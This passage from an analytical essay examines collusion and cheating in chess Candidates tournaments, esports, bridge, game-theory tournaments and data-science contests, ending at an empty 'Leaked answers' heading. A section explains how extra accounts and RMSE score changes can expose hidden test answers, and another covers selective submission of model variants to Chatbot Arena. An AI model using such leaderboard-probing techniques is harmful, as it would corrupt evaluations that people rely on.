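Chess players can collude without either of them losing. From 1950 to 1962, the challenger for the world title came from the Candidates tournament, in which every entrant played every other several times. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, so two partners always got one point in total from a game between them. If they agreed in advance to draw, they could stop after a few moves, rest, and put their effort into games against outsiders. Both players benefited at once, so neither owed the other a favor.

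Soviet players won all five of these tournaments. After the last, at Curaçao in 1962, the American grandmaster Bobby Fischer accused them in *Sports Illustrated* of fixing world chess. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, he alleged that Soviet players arranged draws in advance and advised each other during games, and that one of them, Viktor Korchnoi, deliberately lost to the three who were in contention: Tigran Petrosian, Efim Geller and Paul Keres. Unlike a draw, a thrown game moves points from one member of the coalition to another with a better chance of winning. Fischer vowed never to play in such a tournament again, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Fischer Says Russ Chessmen Prevent Honest Competition* (1962). A Soviet sports newspaper called the charges lies, The Courier-Journal reported in *Russians Deny They Cheated*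 (1962).

Petrosian, Geller and Keres had drawn all 12 of their games with each other, in an average of 19 moves. Fischer finished fourth, three and a half points behind Petrosian, so he might well not have won even if they had played every game out. Forty years later Yuri Averbakh, who had headed the Soviet team at Curaçao, said that the three had agreed to draw with each other. His statement supports Fischer's charge about the draws, but not the one against Korchnoi.

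Without such an admission, a string of draws is weak evidence of collusion. Strong players are hard to beat, and a draw between close rivals is often a sensible result for both. A commenter in *Soviet Cheating in FIDE Competition*, a Chess.com thread, points out that three leading American grandmasters, Wesley So, Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, commonly draw with each other, and asks whether that is collusion too. The rules also allow a player to offer a draw during the game, so two tired opponents can accept half a point each without having discussed it beforehand.

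Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, looked for a pattern that individual caution would not produce. They compared results from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national championships between 1940 and 1978. In the national championships, Soviet players had no foreign opponents to save their energy for. If they drew with each other in international tournaments only because they were evenly matched, they should have drawn about as often at home. Moul and Nye concluded that the results fit a model in which the Soviets drew on purpose to concentrate on foreign opponents, and not one in which they competed with one another. *Cheating in world chess championships is nothing new, study suggests*, a WashU press release on an earlier draft, reports that Soviet players also did noticeably better against the rest of the field in critical tournaments than their ratings and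 past results predicted.

To estimate how much the draws helped, Moul and Nye simulated the five Candidates tournaments with and without collusion. Soviet players won all five in 60% of simulations with collusion and 25% without. If the five events were equally hard to win, a Soviet player had about a 90% chance of winning each one with collusion and 76% without. So the Soviets were strong favourites either way, but collusion cut the risk of a non-Soviet player winning by more than half.

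WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) reports draft estimates of the chance of a Soviet sweep: above 75% with collusion and just under 25% without it. These estimates depend on the details of the model and data.

The study also does not fully rule out an innocent explanation. Each Soviet player abroad might have decided independently to save effort against strong compatriots and try to beat weaker foreigners. Two players who both reason this way will draw quickly without any pact, and their results will look much like collusion.

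### Feeding points in esports

In a battle royale game, dozens of players or teams land on one map and fight until only one is left. Organisers usually award points for both the finishing place and each opponent eliminated, and add them up over several matches. A player can therefore help a rival by walking into the rival's line of fire. This creates a new point for the rival, whereas a chess player who throws a game gives up the point that the opponent receives. The helper loses only what he or she would have gone on to earn in that match, which is worth almost nothing to someone with no chance of qualifying. Several players can also let the same rival eliminate them. If an elimination is worth one point, four helpers who do this in each of ten matches add 40 points to the rival's score.

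Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, banned a group of players for 14 days for colluding in the third week of online qualifiers for the game's 2019 World Cup, and withheld their prizes for that week. Its *Weekend issues update and competitive ruling* (2019) states that they colluded across several matches on 28 April. One of them had scored enough to reach the finals in New York, and his place went to the next eligible player. The rules prohibited opponents from fighting as a team, planning their movements together, signalling to each other or dropping items for each other to collect.

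Damion "XXiF" Cook, a professional player, lost his place in the Fortnite World Cup finals. Mein-MMO's *How Epic Games Punishes the Fortnite Pro Who Tried to Cheat* describes the accusation that opponents had let him eliminate them so that he would qualify. Cook denied any arrangement. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Fortnite pro disqualified from World Cup finals for cheating*, he said that one of the supposed helpers was no friend of his and had landed near him as a fan might land near a favourite streamer. Any case of point-feeding is difficult to judge because a helper can act without the beneficiary's consent. Epic ruled that there had been collusion, but its announcement did not describe the evidence. Cook served his ban and, as Upcomer's *Two cheaters, XXiF and Ronaldo, qualify for the Fortnite World Cup* reports, qualified again in the eighth week.

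Teaming was a small share of the offences Epic caught. For the first week of the qualifiers, Epic Games' *Competitive Game Integrity* (2019) lists eight accounts banned for teaming and 1,163 for playing in more than one region. Epic also banned one player for 72 hours for disconnecting on purpose to deny an opponent points for the elimination, which is the reverse of feeding.

Opponents can also trade favours during a match. In December 2024, two professional teams in the battle royale game *PUBG*, 17Gaming and Tianba Esports, agreed mid-match to swap landing places because the terrain suited them better that way. PUBG Esports' *Tournament Ruling* (2024) deducted two points from each team. It treated the swap as conduct that could lead to match-fixing, but did not find that the teams had fixed a result.

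Organisers often have only the play itself to judge by. In *Teamfight Tactics*, eight players each build a squad of characters that automatically fights one opponent's squad each round. During the game's top international event in March 2025, viewers suspected Cao "Shitouren" Liang of losing a round on purpose so that a third player, Li Guangcan, would advance. Enriquez explains in *Riot Games responds to win trading allegations in TFT* that Cao could no longer reach the final himself. Losing would therefore have done him little harm.

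Riot Games' final ruling, *Cao “Shitouren” Liang*, describes how the publisher first cleared Cao and then reversed its decision. On the day of the match, Riot judged his choices unconventional but found no compelling evidence of intent. Its partners then sent more evidence. Cao had passed up a character upgrade that he had the money and time to make. He had also chosen an item 16 seconds after a fight began, though at that stage of every other game in the event he had opened the item menu before the fight. Later he moved three items from a stronger character to a weaker one. Riot had already considered and excused the item transfer, but decided that the three actions together showed a pattern his explanations could not account for. It suspended him until 14 July and took away his prize money.

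Riot punished Cao for deliberately playing badly, which its rules prohibit whether or not anyone else is involved. Enriquez's *Riot Games bans Shitouren from competitive TFT* reports that a Riot official said the company had found no evidence of coordination. A rule against deliberately playing badly lets an organiser act against a thrown result without proving an agreement, although the organiser still has to prove intent.

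An organiser can also mistake good play for collusion. In July 2026 Nimble Neuron, which makes the survival game *Eternal Return*, took away all the points that two teams, Crimson Bunflies and hana, had earned in one round of a regional final. Nimble Neuron's *Statement on Round 6 of the Lumia Rivals Cup* explains that a team may use a rival's position to its own advantage but may not help the rival. The organiser did not penalise the two teams for chasing a third across the map together until it was out, though many viewers disliked this. It objected because Crimson Bunflies had spent its own resources on a device that let hana leave an area safely, and because hana had left alive a Crimson Bunflies player who was down and easy to eliminate.

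Hana replied that the area was about to become off limits and that reaching safety came first. Writing as the company's esports director in *Lumia Rivals Cup*, Yoon accepted this explanation, called the ruling a misjudgment and promised the team the prize money it would otherwise have won. The ruling against Crimson Bunflies stood. Giving a rival something at one's own expense is harder to explain innocently than declining to attack.

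### What repayment patterns, simulations and confessions can prove

The sumo study gives strong evidence that wrestlers rigged bouts, but it cannot show which ones. If half of the last-day bouts on the margin were rigged and the rest were even contests, the wrestler who needed the win would win 75% of them, and a third of those wins would be honest. An organiser who punished both wrestlers after every such win would then be wrong one time in three, even in this most suspicious group. Playing Pasts, a sports-history magazine, draws the same distinction between patterns of match-fixing and individual instances. Evidence of repayment is valuable because it rules out explanations that a high win rate leaves open. Such evidence is available only where the same contestants meet repeatedly and settle at least part of the debt in results, so it would miss bouts that wrestlers sold entirely for cash.

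A simulation is better at showing how much collusion changed an outcome than whether it took place. Learning only that the Soviets had won all five tournaments would raise a 50% prior probability of collusion to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.25), or about 71%. This modest increase depends on the model being right. Most of the case against the Soviet players comes from the pattern of draws and Averbakh's account.

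Confessions, messages and recordings can identify the people involved and show that they made an agreement, which results alone rarely do. In 2025 Chinese authorities penalised 41 players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in a match-fixing and bribery case that began with leaked audio, according to INTERPOL's *IST Bi-Weekly Bulletin* (2025). Three grandmasters received lifetime bans. But such evidence covers only the people whom someone recorded or chose to name, so it doesn't reliably show how common the practice is. An informer may also be lying or acting on a grudge. In sumo, the two insiders' lists became much more credible once Duggan and Levitt found that the men on them had markedly different results specifically in the bouts where rigging would benefit them.

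## Forbidden information between partners in bridge and esports

Partners in a team game share every score, so neither can gain by betraying the other, and they don't need the trust that sumo wrestlers need when they trade bouts and one must later return the favour. The organiser expects partners to help each other and restricts only what they may communicate and how. Because partners are scored as one, a pair that breaks these limits is colluding in a looser sense than two rivals would be. Bridge officials still call it collusive cheating, and a 2015 scandal left a detailed record of how investigators try to prove that a secret code exists.

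### What bridge partners may tell each other

Bridge is a card game for two pairs. Each of the four players holds 13 cards, hidden from the others. The players first bid in an auction, and the pair that bids highest commits to winning a certain number of the 13 tricks, each of which consists of one card from every player. One member of that pair, the declarer, then tries to win those tricks against the other pair, the defenders. A defender plays the first card, the opening lead, and the declarer's partner then lays their hand face up for the declarer to play. Each defender can now see 26 cards, those in their own hand and the exposed one, while their partner and the declarer hold the other 26.

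Bridge partners may inform each other only through their bids and the cards they play. They may agree, for example, that leading a low card promises a high one in the same suit, as long as they disclose the agreement to their opponents. They may not communicate through gestures, remarks or how they put down a card. Under Law 73 of duplicate bridge, the form played in tournaments, exchanging information by a secret prearranged method is "the gravest possible offence".

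A single yes-or-no fact about a partner's hand can decide a bridge match. Suppose a defender can defeat the contract by leading a heart if their partner has the king of hearts, but must lead something else if the declarer has it. With no other clue, the defender has an even chance of guessing right. In a team match, the defender's team-mates play the same cards at another table, and the difference between the two results is converted into international match points (IMPs). A common contract, nine tricks without trumps, can score 600 points for the declarer's side if it succeeds and 100 for the defenders if it fails by one trick. If the team-mates make the contract at their table, the right guess gains the defender's team 12 IMPs and the wrong one gains nothing. A secret signal that removes the guess therefore gains the team 6 IMPs on average.

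### The accusations of 2015

In August 2015 Boye Brogeland, a Norwegian professional, lost a quarter-final of the Spingold, a leading American team event, by one IMP. His opponents included Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, an Israeli pair who had won the event as his team-mates the year before. Brogeland spent the next day going through the records of the match and concluded that the two were cheating. Later that month he set up a website to accuse them publicly.

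Other players joined in by studying video of past tournaments, especially the 2014 European championships in Opatija, Croatia. In top events, a screen across the table stops partners from seeing each other during the auction, and players pass their bids through on a tray. A code therefore has to use something that both partners can see or hear. Per-Ola Cullin, a Swedish international, suggested that Fisher and Schwartz used the board, the flat case that holds the cards for a deal. According to him, where one of them put the board after taking it off the tray showed which suit he was strong in.

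Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, noticed in the videos that another pair, Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, laid some of their opening leads vertically on the table and others horizontally. The two Italians, who played for Monaco, were then ranked first and second in the world. Mevius sent her findings to Brogeland, who gave Fantoni a chance to confess before they became public. Fantoni did not confess, and the American expert Kit Woolsey published an analysis on 13 September. By the end of the month, WGCU (2015), an American public radio station, was reporting that Germany, Israel and Monaco had withdrawn their teams from the Bermuda Bowl, the sport's world team championship.

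### How to test a suspected code

An investigator must first state the suspected code precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. The investigator then uses it to predict the hidden holding from each gesture in hands that played no part in finding the code, and compares how often the predictions are right with how often guesses would be. Fresh hands matter because anyone who searches long enough through a fixed set of hands will find some pattern that fits them.

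The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) describes how one such code was worked out and tested. Mevius noticed in Monaco's match against Russia that the pair placed the cards they led either vertically or horizontally, and she worked out a meaning from the matches against Poland, the Netherlands and England. A vertical lead meant that the leader held an ace, king or queen in that suit that the other players had not yet seen, and a horizontal lead meant that the leader held none. She then tested the code on the matches against Norway and Sweden, which she had not yet used, and again on Poland. Woolsey received the code without learning which matches she had used. He added that a vertical card could also be a singleton, the leader's only card in the suit, and reported that the code predicted the orientation of 82 out of 85 leads.

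The European Bridge League, which runs the championships, then appointed its own volunteer experts. One of them, Nicolas Hammond, examined all 13 of the pair's matches at Opatija and later separated out the seven that Mevius had not used. He also examined video of the 2013 Bermuda Bowl. His counts below test only the simpler code, without the singleton rule.

| Leads | Vertical, with honour | Vertical, without | Horizontal, with honour | Horizontal, without | Correct |
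|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 matches at Opatija | 42 | 5 | 3 | 62 | 104 of 112 |
| The seven matches Mevius had not used | 27 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 59 of 59 |
| 2013 Bermuda Bowl | 6 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 19 of 20 |

The second row is the best test. If orientation had nothing to do with the hand, the chance of a perfect fit would be about one in 48 quadrillion, because there are that many ways to choose which 27 of the 59 cards lie vertically and only one of them fits the code. Hammond left out three singletons and a card whose position changed several times. Even if all four had contradicted the code, the code would still have matched 59 of 63 cards.

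Miguel Angel Canela, one of the players' experts, called the exercise "fishing for a hypothesis" and reported another code, supplied by the defence, that he considered comparable on the same hands. Under that code, a card was vertical if the suit contained a king, or an ace and a four, or five cards without a jack, or if Nunes was leading a singleton. A good fit to old data therefore proves little, but nobody reported that the rival code had predicted new leads, and it is hard to see how a partner could use it. Greg Lawler, one of the league's experts, addressed the same objection with a calculation. He put the chance of Woolsey's result under random placement below 10⁻¹⁴, so even if the accusers had tried a million codes, the chance that any of them would fit so well was below 10⁻⁸.

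Marjolaine Viret, for the players, accused the league of the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to treat the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent as the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. The two can differ greatly when guilt is rare. The difference matters little here if the only innocent explanation is pure chance, because a probability of one in 48 quadrillion would outweigh even a belief that only one pair in a million used such a code. It matters more if some innocent habit could link a card's angle to the leader's honours, but according to the league, the players never proposed one.

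Classifying a card as vertical or horizontal was also partly a matter of judgment, and Hammond admitted that he had assigned some clearly diagonal cards to the nearer category. Carlo Colombo, another expert for the players, wrote a program to measure the angles. Of 113 cards, 98 lay within 20 degrees of horizontal or vertical and none lay between 40 and 50 degrees. So some cards were diagonal, but few could easily have gone into either category. The players argued that proper measurement cut the share of matches from about 91% to 84%, which would still be far better than guessing.

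### Confessions and bans

The four cases that reached the European Bridge League's disciplinary commission ended differently. In May 2016 the league announced in *EBL Disciplinary Commission 19.05.2016* (2016) that Fisher and Schwartz could never play together again and could not enter its events separately for five years. They maintained their innocence and said they had passed a lie-detector test, but did not appeal against that ban. The American Contract Bridge League expelled them, and its appeal body upheld the expulsion, according to the bridge site Neapolitan Club. Their team-mates in the 2015 Spingold lost the titles and ranking points they had earned there. The Israel Bridge Federation gave up two European team titles won with the pair, and later banned both men permanently.

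According to the English Bridge Union (2016), the German pair Josef Piekarek and Alexander Smirnov pleaded guilty to showing the strength of their hands by where they placed their bidding cards on the tray. They received four-year bans and a lifetime ban from playing together. During the investigation, they said they had felt they could compete with other cheating pairs only by cheating too. If other players reason this way, failing to catch one pair can lead others to cheat. However, Piekarek and Smirnov had a reason to say this, because it made them look less like instigators.

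According to Neapolitan Club, the commission found that Cezary Balicki and Adam Zmudzinski of Poland had broken a general conduct rule, but that the evidence did not support convicting them of exchanging information by a prearranged method. The commission imposed no sanction.

Fantoni and Nunes received the same bans as Fisher and Schwartz in July 2016. The commission agreed with the pair that matches used to discover the code could not also verify it, so it relied on the other seven matches. It did not think that occasional departures from the code cleared the players, because a pair might depart from it to avoid detection. That may be true, but the code is harder to disprove if an accuser can explain away every departure this way.

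### The reversal at the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Fantoni and Nunes appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a tribunal in Lausanne that settles sports disputes. In January 2018 it lifted the European bans by two votes to one. Both sides had accepted "comfortable satisfaction" as the standard of proof, which lies between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The panel required greater certainty for more serious charges. It read Law 73 as requiring both that the partners had arranged a method beforehand and that they had used it to exchange information. The league had described one particular code, so the majority asked whether that code existed.

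The majority thought the alleged code's inconsistencies counted against it. At least 15 cards lay at angles between 20 and 70 degrees, which might have confused a partner, and eight of the 112 leads gave the wrong message. The code also seemed to conflict with Slavinsky, the pair's legal system for choosing leads. The league argued that Slavinsky distinguished only two of four possible kinds of holding, and that the secret signal would separate all four. But Slavinsky treated a jack as a high honour and the alleged code did not.

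The league's bridge expert, Bas Drijver, called the code the best ever, but he had reviewed only eight to ten hands and said that he was no expert on Slavinsky leads. The players' expert, Carlos Fernández Sanchiz, had studied more than 50 hands. He said that the code could not apply in 21 of them, and that in five the defenders had played in a way that made no sense if they had received the signal. The majority found him more convincing than Drijver. Two of the league's statisticians acknowledged that they might be looking at only part of a larger code. The majority was unwilling to punish the players for a partial code that might turn out to be quite different, or not to exist.

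The code's occasional errors are a weak argument for the players, because a code can sometimes be wrong and still be very useful. In Hammond's count of 112 leads, the leader had a hidden honour 40% of the time overall, but 89% of the time when the card was vertical and 5% when it was horizontal. Four of the eight misses were singletons, which Woolsey's version of the code might have explained. It is also unsurprising that a signal made on every lead often told the partner nothing new. The five hands on which the defenders apparently ignored the signal are better evidence for the players, because a signal is useless if nobody acts on it.

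The majority also distrusted the calculations. In one, Hammond counted only cards within ten degrees of vertical or horizontal, which removed 35 of 104 leads. The majority objected that leaving out cards that do not fit a code can only make the code look more accurate. This is a fair criticism of that calculation, but Hammond's count of 112 had kept the diagonal cards and still found 104 matches. The majority's specific complaints about the fresh data concerned the Bermuda Bowl, where the video was poor and nobody had measured the angles. It gave no comparable reason for setting aside the 59 matches out of 59 from Opatija.

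The panel stressed that its decision did not mean the players were innocent, and that better evidence could lead to a different result. The majority rejected these particular statistics because of how the league had selected and classified the data, and because the code behind them seemed incomplete. The award is narrower than a reaction published by Neapolitan Club, which concluded that federations could no longer rely on statistics alone.

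The ruling did not restore the players' reputation. The American Contract Bridge League had expelled them in 2016, and the court noted that the League had relied on a different and more complex code involving noises and the spacing of bidding cards. When Italy named Fantoni in its team for an online European qualifier in 2021, every other country refused to play against it, according to The Spectator Australia. Scotland, Italy's first opponent, led the boycott. The boycotting players punished Fantoni, along with his new team-mates, for something the court had found unproven.

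### Cheating online since 2020

When the pandemic moved elite bridge online in 2020, partners no longer needed a code to exchange forbidden information. They could telephone or message each other from home, and their opponents would see nothing unusual on screen. A player could also open a second account as a spectator and look at all four hands, known as self-kibitzing. In July 2020 Michal Nowosadzki, a Polish professional who had won the Bermuda Bowl in 2015 and 2019, admitted to self-kibitzing.

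Self-kibitzing needs no accomplice, so a player who does it alone is cheating but not colluding. The results can look much like those of collusion, because in both cases a player's decisions turn out well too often given the cards the player was supposed to see. Investigators have no gesture to match against a hidden card, so they have to rely on the bids and plays, which may also reflect skill, luck or an unusual style. This makes it harder to tell whether a player cheated alone or with a partner.

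The University of Cincinnati's *After year of ‘rampant’ cheating, elite bridge tries to clean up* (2021) summarises reporting by The New York Times, which interviewed leading players, league officials and data analysts. They described a surge in cheating, followed by a backlog of cases in a complicated disciplinary system. It is difficult to say how much of the surge was an increase in cheating and how much was easier detection from the complete records of online play.

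Some organisers acted without waiting for verdicts. *Bridge* (de Botton, 2022) recounts how Brogeland and another Norwegian player, Thomas Charlsen, analysed the hands of suspect players and in effect barred them from a new series of events, the World Bridge Tour. An organiser who controls invitations can act on evidence that might not satisfy a court, but an innocent player who is excluded may have no way to clear their name.

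Ordinary tournaments receive much less scrutiny. Zeckhauser argues in *Cheating Detection* that the successful cases have mostly involved top players, and that ordinary cheats know that probably nobody is watching them. In his view, existing methods fail to punish cheats, deter others or clear the wrongly accused. The 2015 cases support him on how much work a conviction takes. Volunteers had to find the videos, work out the codes and classify hundreds of cards, and even then one of the four prosecutions failed at first instance and another on appeal.

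### Coaches who saw hidden positions in Counter-Strike

*Counter-Strike* is a shooting game in which two teams of five compete over a series of short rounds. Each team normally learns where its opponents are only by seeing or hearing them. As in bridge, one hidden fact can give a team a large advantage. For example, a team that knows which of two entrances its opponents have left unguarded can send all its players there.

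A coach may watch the match from his own players' views and speak to them when the rules allow. But for several years, a bug in the game could leave a coach's view fixed at a point on the map, from which he might see opponents moving. In August 2020, the tournament organisers ESL and DreamHack banned three coaches for exploiting it. The Esports Integrity Commission, an industry body that investigates cheating, then searched recordings of past matches for the bug and sanctioned 37 coaches in September.

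Like a bridge player who signalled an honour, a coach who passed on what he saw gave team-mates information they were not supposed to have, and the whole team benefited. But the bridge player was entitled to know his own cards and broke the rules only by how he described them, whereas the coach had no right to the information. The coach also needed no code, because he could use a permitted voice channel to tell his players where to go. They might follow his advice without knowing its source, so he could cheat for the team without any of them agreeing to it.

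Bridge investigators could see the cards on the table but had to infer that their angle carried a message. In *Counter-Strike*, recordings could show that a coach had the forbidden view and for how long. But a coach could run into the bug that gave it by accident, and seeing an opponent did not prove that he had told anyone. To establish that, an investigator would need the team's voice recordings, an admission, or a pattern of moves that the players could not otherwise explain.

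## Duplicate entries and shared answers in computing contests

In 2004, researchers at the University of Southampton entered 112 programs in a game-playing tournament. The programs used a secret code to recognise each other, and most gave up points to help a chosen few, which took the first three places. In data-science contests, some people gain a similar advantage by opening several accounts, and others share answers. When one person owns all the entries, the collusion doesn't depend on trust or the threat of punishment, because there is no partner who might defect.

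### Programs that recognised each other

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, organised an anniversary repeat in 2004. This time entrants could submit more than one program, and in one version of the contest random errors, or noise, sometimes altered a move.

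The programs had no way to communicate outside the game, so Southampton's used their opening moves to recognise each other. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. Each Southampton program began with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did, and checked whether the opponent's sequence matched one of the team's two codes. One code identified a leader and the other a helper. A helper that met its leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the helper none. Helpers cooperated with each other and always defected against programs they did not recognise.

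In a 200-round game, ignoring the opening, a leader scored about 1,000 points against a helper, while an outsider that defected in response to the helper's defections scored about 200. Two ordinary programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 each. Each helper therefore put its leader about 800 points ahead of a rival, about 400 from raising the leader's score and 400 from lowering the rival's.

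Strangers can match a short code by accident, but a long one uses up rounds and is more likely to contain an error. If one move in ten goes wrong, two partners who each play a seven-move code will both finish without error only 23% of the time. Southampton therefore used error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves so that the partner can still recognise a slightly garbled sequence. The 2004 programs used seven moves and could tolerate one error in each sequence, which raised the calculated chance of mutual recognition to 72%. The team's 15-move code from 2005 tolerated three errors and raised it to 89%.

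Southampton entered 112 of the tournament's 223 programs, in four teams of 28. Grossman (2004), in the *Wired* report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the number at 60, but 112 is supported by both Southampton's own paper and a rival's account, Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. According to the rival account, Southampton's programs took the top three places in the version without noise. The winner scored 117,057 points, about 16% more than the best program from any other entrant, which scored 100,611. Many of Southampton's helper programs finished at the bottom of the table, according to Grossman. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told her that it would have won with around 20 programs.

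Helpers can do much better in a noisy game. In one set of simulations, Rogers and colleagues put a leader and four helpers up against 18 other programs. The leader came first and the helpers took the next four places. Noise repeatedly broke up cooperation between ordinary programs, but helpers that had recognised each other kept cooperating. Repeating the tournament and eliminating the weakest program each time, an obvious remedy, did not stop the team in their simulations. The team of five won every time in a noisy contest that eliminated the program with the lowest cumulative score.

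### Whether Southampton's win was legitimate

Southampton broke no rule, since the organisers had invited multiple entries and, according to Slany and Kienreich, the call for participation explicitly allowed cooperative strategies. The university's announcement, Lewis (2004), *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, openly described a solution that allowed agents "to collude, rather than compete with each other".

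The economist John Quiggin, commenting on Bertram's blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), objected that the Southampton group had "won" only if one counted top places, since its average score was low. Kendall conceded to Grossman that, with multiple entries allowed, it was hard to tell whether the strategy would beat tit for tat under the original rules. The winning program played tit for tat against programs outside its group, but in Southampton's own noisy test field of 18 programs, tit for tat without helpers came sixth. The win was therefore due mostly to the helpers, although the contest was meant to find the best individual strategy.

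Slany and Kienreich had tried to win in the same way. They submitted a leader with 11,110 numbered clones, expecting the organisers to admit them all, but the organisers let only one clone play. They estimated that another 100 clones would have given their best program about 196,000 points and Southampton's about 137,000. They also entered a helper as Constantin Ionescu, an invented Romanian student, and put typing errors in his email to make him more convincing. The organisers apparently did not notice. Permission to enter several programs does not cover inventing an entrant, and this trick would work just as well in a contest that allowed one entry per person.

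For the 2005 tournament, the organisers capped entries at 20 per entrant. Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, examined that year's noisy version, which had 165 programs. Three entrants each used a leader and 19 helpers, and Southampton's leader won again despite the cap. Au recalculated the results with some of each team's helpers removed. For each helper removed per team, the average score of Au's own best program rose by 3.9 points a game, but that of Southampton's leader rose by only 0.33. Au's program came first once at least nine helpers per team were removed, so a cap of about half the size would have changed the winner.

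Another league in 2005 accepted only one program per team. After a rival narrowly beat their program, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-ranked entries seemed to be raising the winner's score. They then found that both entries also cooperated with their own program, which they knew was not colluding, and decided that their suspicion of collusion was probably wrong.

### How extra accounts beat a submission limit

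In a typical data-science contest, contestants predict answers that the organiser keeps hidden, such as which photographs show a dog. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows how well their predictions fit part of the test data. A private leaderboard uses the rest to determine the final ranking. Organisers limit submissions because every public score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A contestant who opens a second account can make twice as many submissions.

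Part of the benefit of extra entries is luck. Even if all entries are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best score tends to rise with the number of entries.

| Number of entries | Expected best score, above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

A contestant who is allowed 10 entries and opens nine more accounts can therefore expect the best score to rise from 1.54 to 2.51. The table assumes that the entries' errors are independent, but slight variations on one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If the correlation between the errors of any two entries is 0.9, each figure falls to about a third of its value.

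The owner of duplicate entries can also use the extra submissions to work out individual answers. Many contests score predictions by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. A contestant who knows how many predictions count can convert this score into a total squared error. Changing a single prediction from 0 to 1 changes that total by 1 − 2*y*, where *y* is the hidden answer, so if the total falls by 399, *y* must be 200. Each submission can expose one answer if the leaderboard shows enough decimal places. If the score does not change, the answer is almost certainly in the private part of the data.

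### What a private leaderboard removes

A private leaderboard removes the gain that comes purely from luck on the public data. If 100 entries are equally good, the one with the best public score should be only average on the private data.

Usually, though, entries also differ in quality, and public scores help the contestant find the better ones. Suppose quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. The entry with the best public score out of 100 averages 2.80 above the mean in public and 0.56 above it in private. With 10 entries, the private gain would be 0.34. The extra entries still help, but they raise the private score much less than the public one.

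The protection of a private leaderboard fails if each account also has its own place in the final ranking. The owner of ten accounts can then submit ten different entries to the private scoring. If the entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of them will again score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The protection also fails if contestants have obtained the answers to the private part.

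### Linked accounts at ImageNet and Zindi

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest was once the leading test of image recognition. Its rules allowed two submissions a week to the test server. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, a period in which the rules allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions over five days in March.

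The organisers said that so many tries let the team pick the best of many similar systems and use test results to choose its next line of research. They called the first advantage small but potentially significant. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it not to submit for 12 months.

The team leader, Ren Wu, argued that the limit applied to each person. The team's paper had five authors, so by his count they were allowed about 260 submissions. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post about the case, objects that this reading would favour whoever could recruit the most collaborators. It adds that no other team seems to have read the rule that way, and that Baidu's team made more submissions than all the others combined. Even on Wu's reading, five people would not have needed 30 accounts or been allowed 40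 submissions in five days. Baidu's internal inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to AIwire (2015), and the company dismissed Wu.

Baidu's accounts all served one team, but similar accounts in other contests may belong to separate people who share their work. Users of the African data-science platform Zindi raised both possibilities in May 2026, during a contest to predict solar radiation that had a $10,000 prize and 1,525 entrants. Five days before it closed, a forum post titled *How to catch a cheater?* (2026) listed eight accounts that had apparently all appeared that day, used their full allowance of 10 submissions and reached very similar high scores. If one person controlled all eight, they had made 80 submissions in a day. The post suggested that someone was using the accounts to approximate the hidden public answers and then tune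 a blend of models to fit them.

The list contained at least one mistake. One user replied that their account was older and that they had last submitted five days earlier. The poster apologised. Zindi reviewed the listed accounts, removed them and several others from the leaderboard, and put their owners on probation. Another user complained that Zindi had caught only the secondary accounts used for probing and had missed the main account that would benefit. If that is right, the penalty did little harm to the person responsible, who could abandon the secondary accounts.

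The next day, a *Community Update* by the Zindi staff member meganomaly (2026) announced that the platform had punished users in several contests for coordinated activity and for sharing submissions. For a first offence, a user loses 2,000 ranking points and cannot win prizes for six months. A second offence brings a permanent ban. Zindi did not publish its evidence about individual users, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those punished had duplicate accounts and how many had colluded with someone else.

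Organisers often do not need to know whether two accounts belong to one person or to two people working together. One set of Zindi contest rules forbids both multiple accounts and sharing code or information between accounts that are not in the same team. Two friends who secretly share code save each other work and can pool what they learn from their separate submission allowances, so they get much the same advantage as one person with two accounts. Tests for similar submissions may flag both arrangements without distinguishing between them.

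### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies that make language models can also benefit from entering many versions. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the one with the highest score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

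This case involves one owner with many entries, not collusion between rival companies, but the arithmetic is the same as for duplicate accounts. If the ratings had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would appear about 20 points better than it was. A company that tested only one model would not get this boost. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect for up to 50 variants and found that the expected best score kept rising with the number of variants.

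Part of the gain from trying several versions and releasing the best comes from real differences between them, and a company could fairly defend that part as ordinary product development. The defence does not cover gains from luck, which would disappear if the site rated the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice. Even then, a company with more private tests would have had more chances to learn what Arena voters like, and a model tuned to their tastes might not be better for other purposes.

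### Leaked answers

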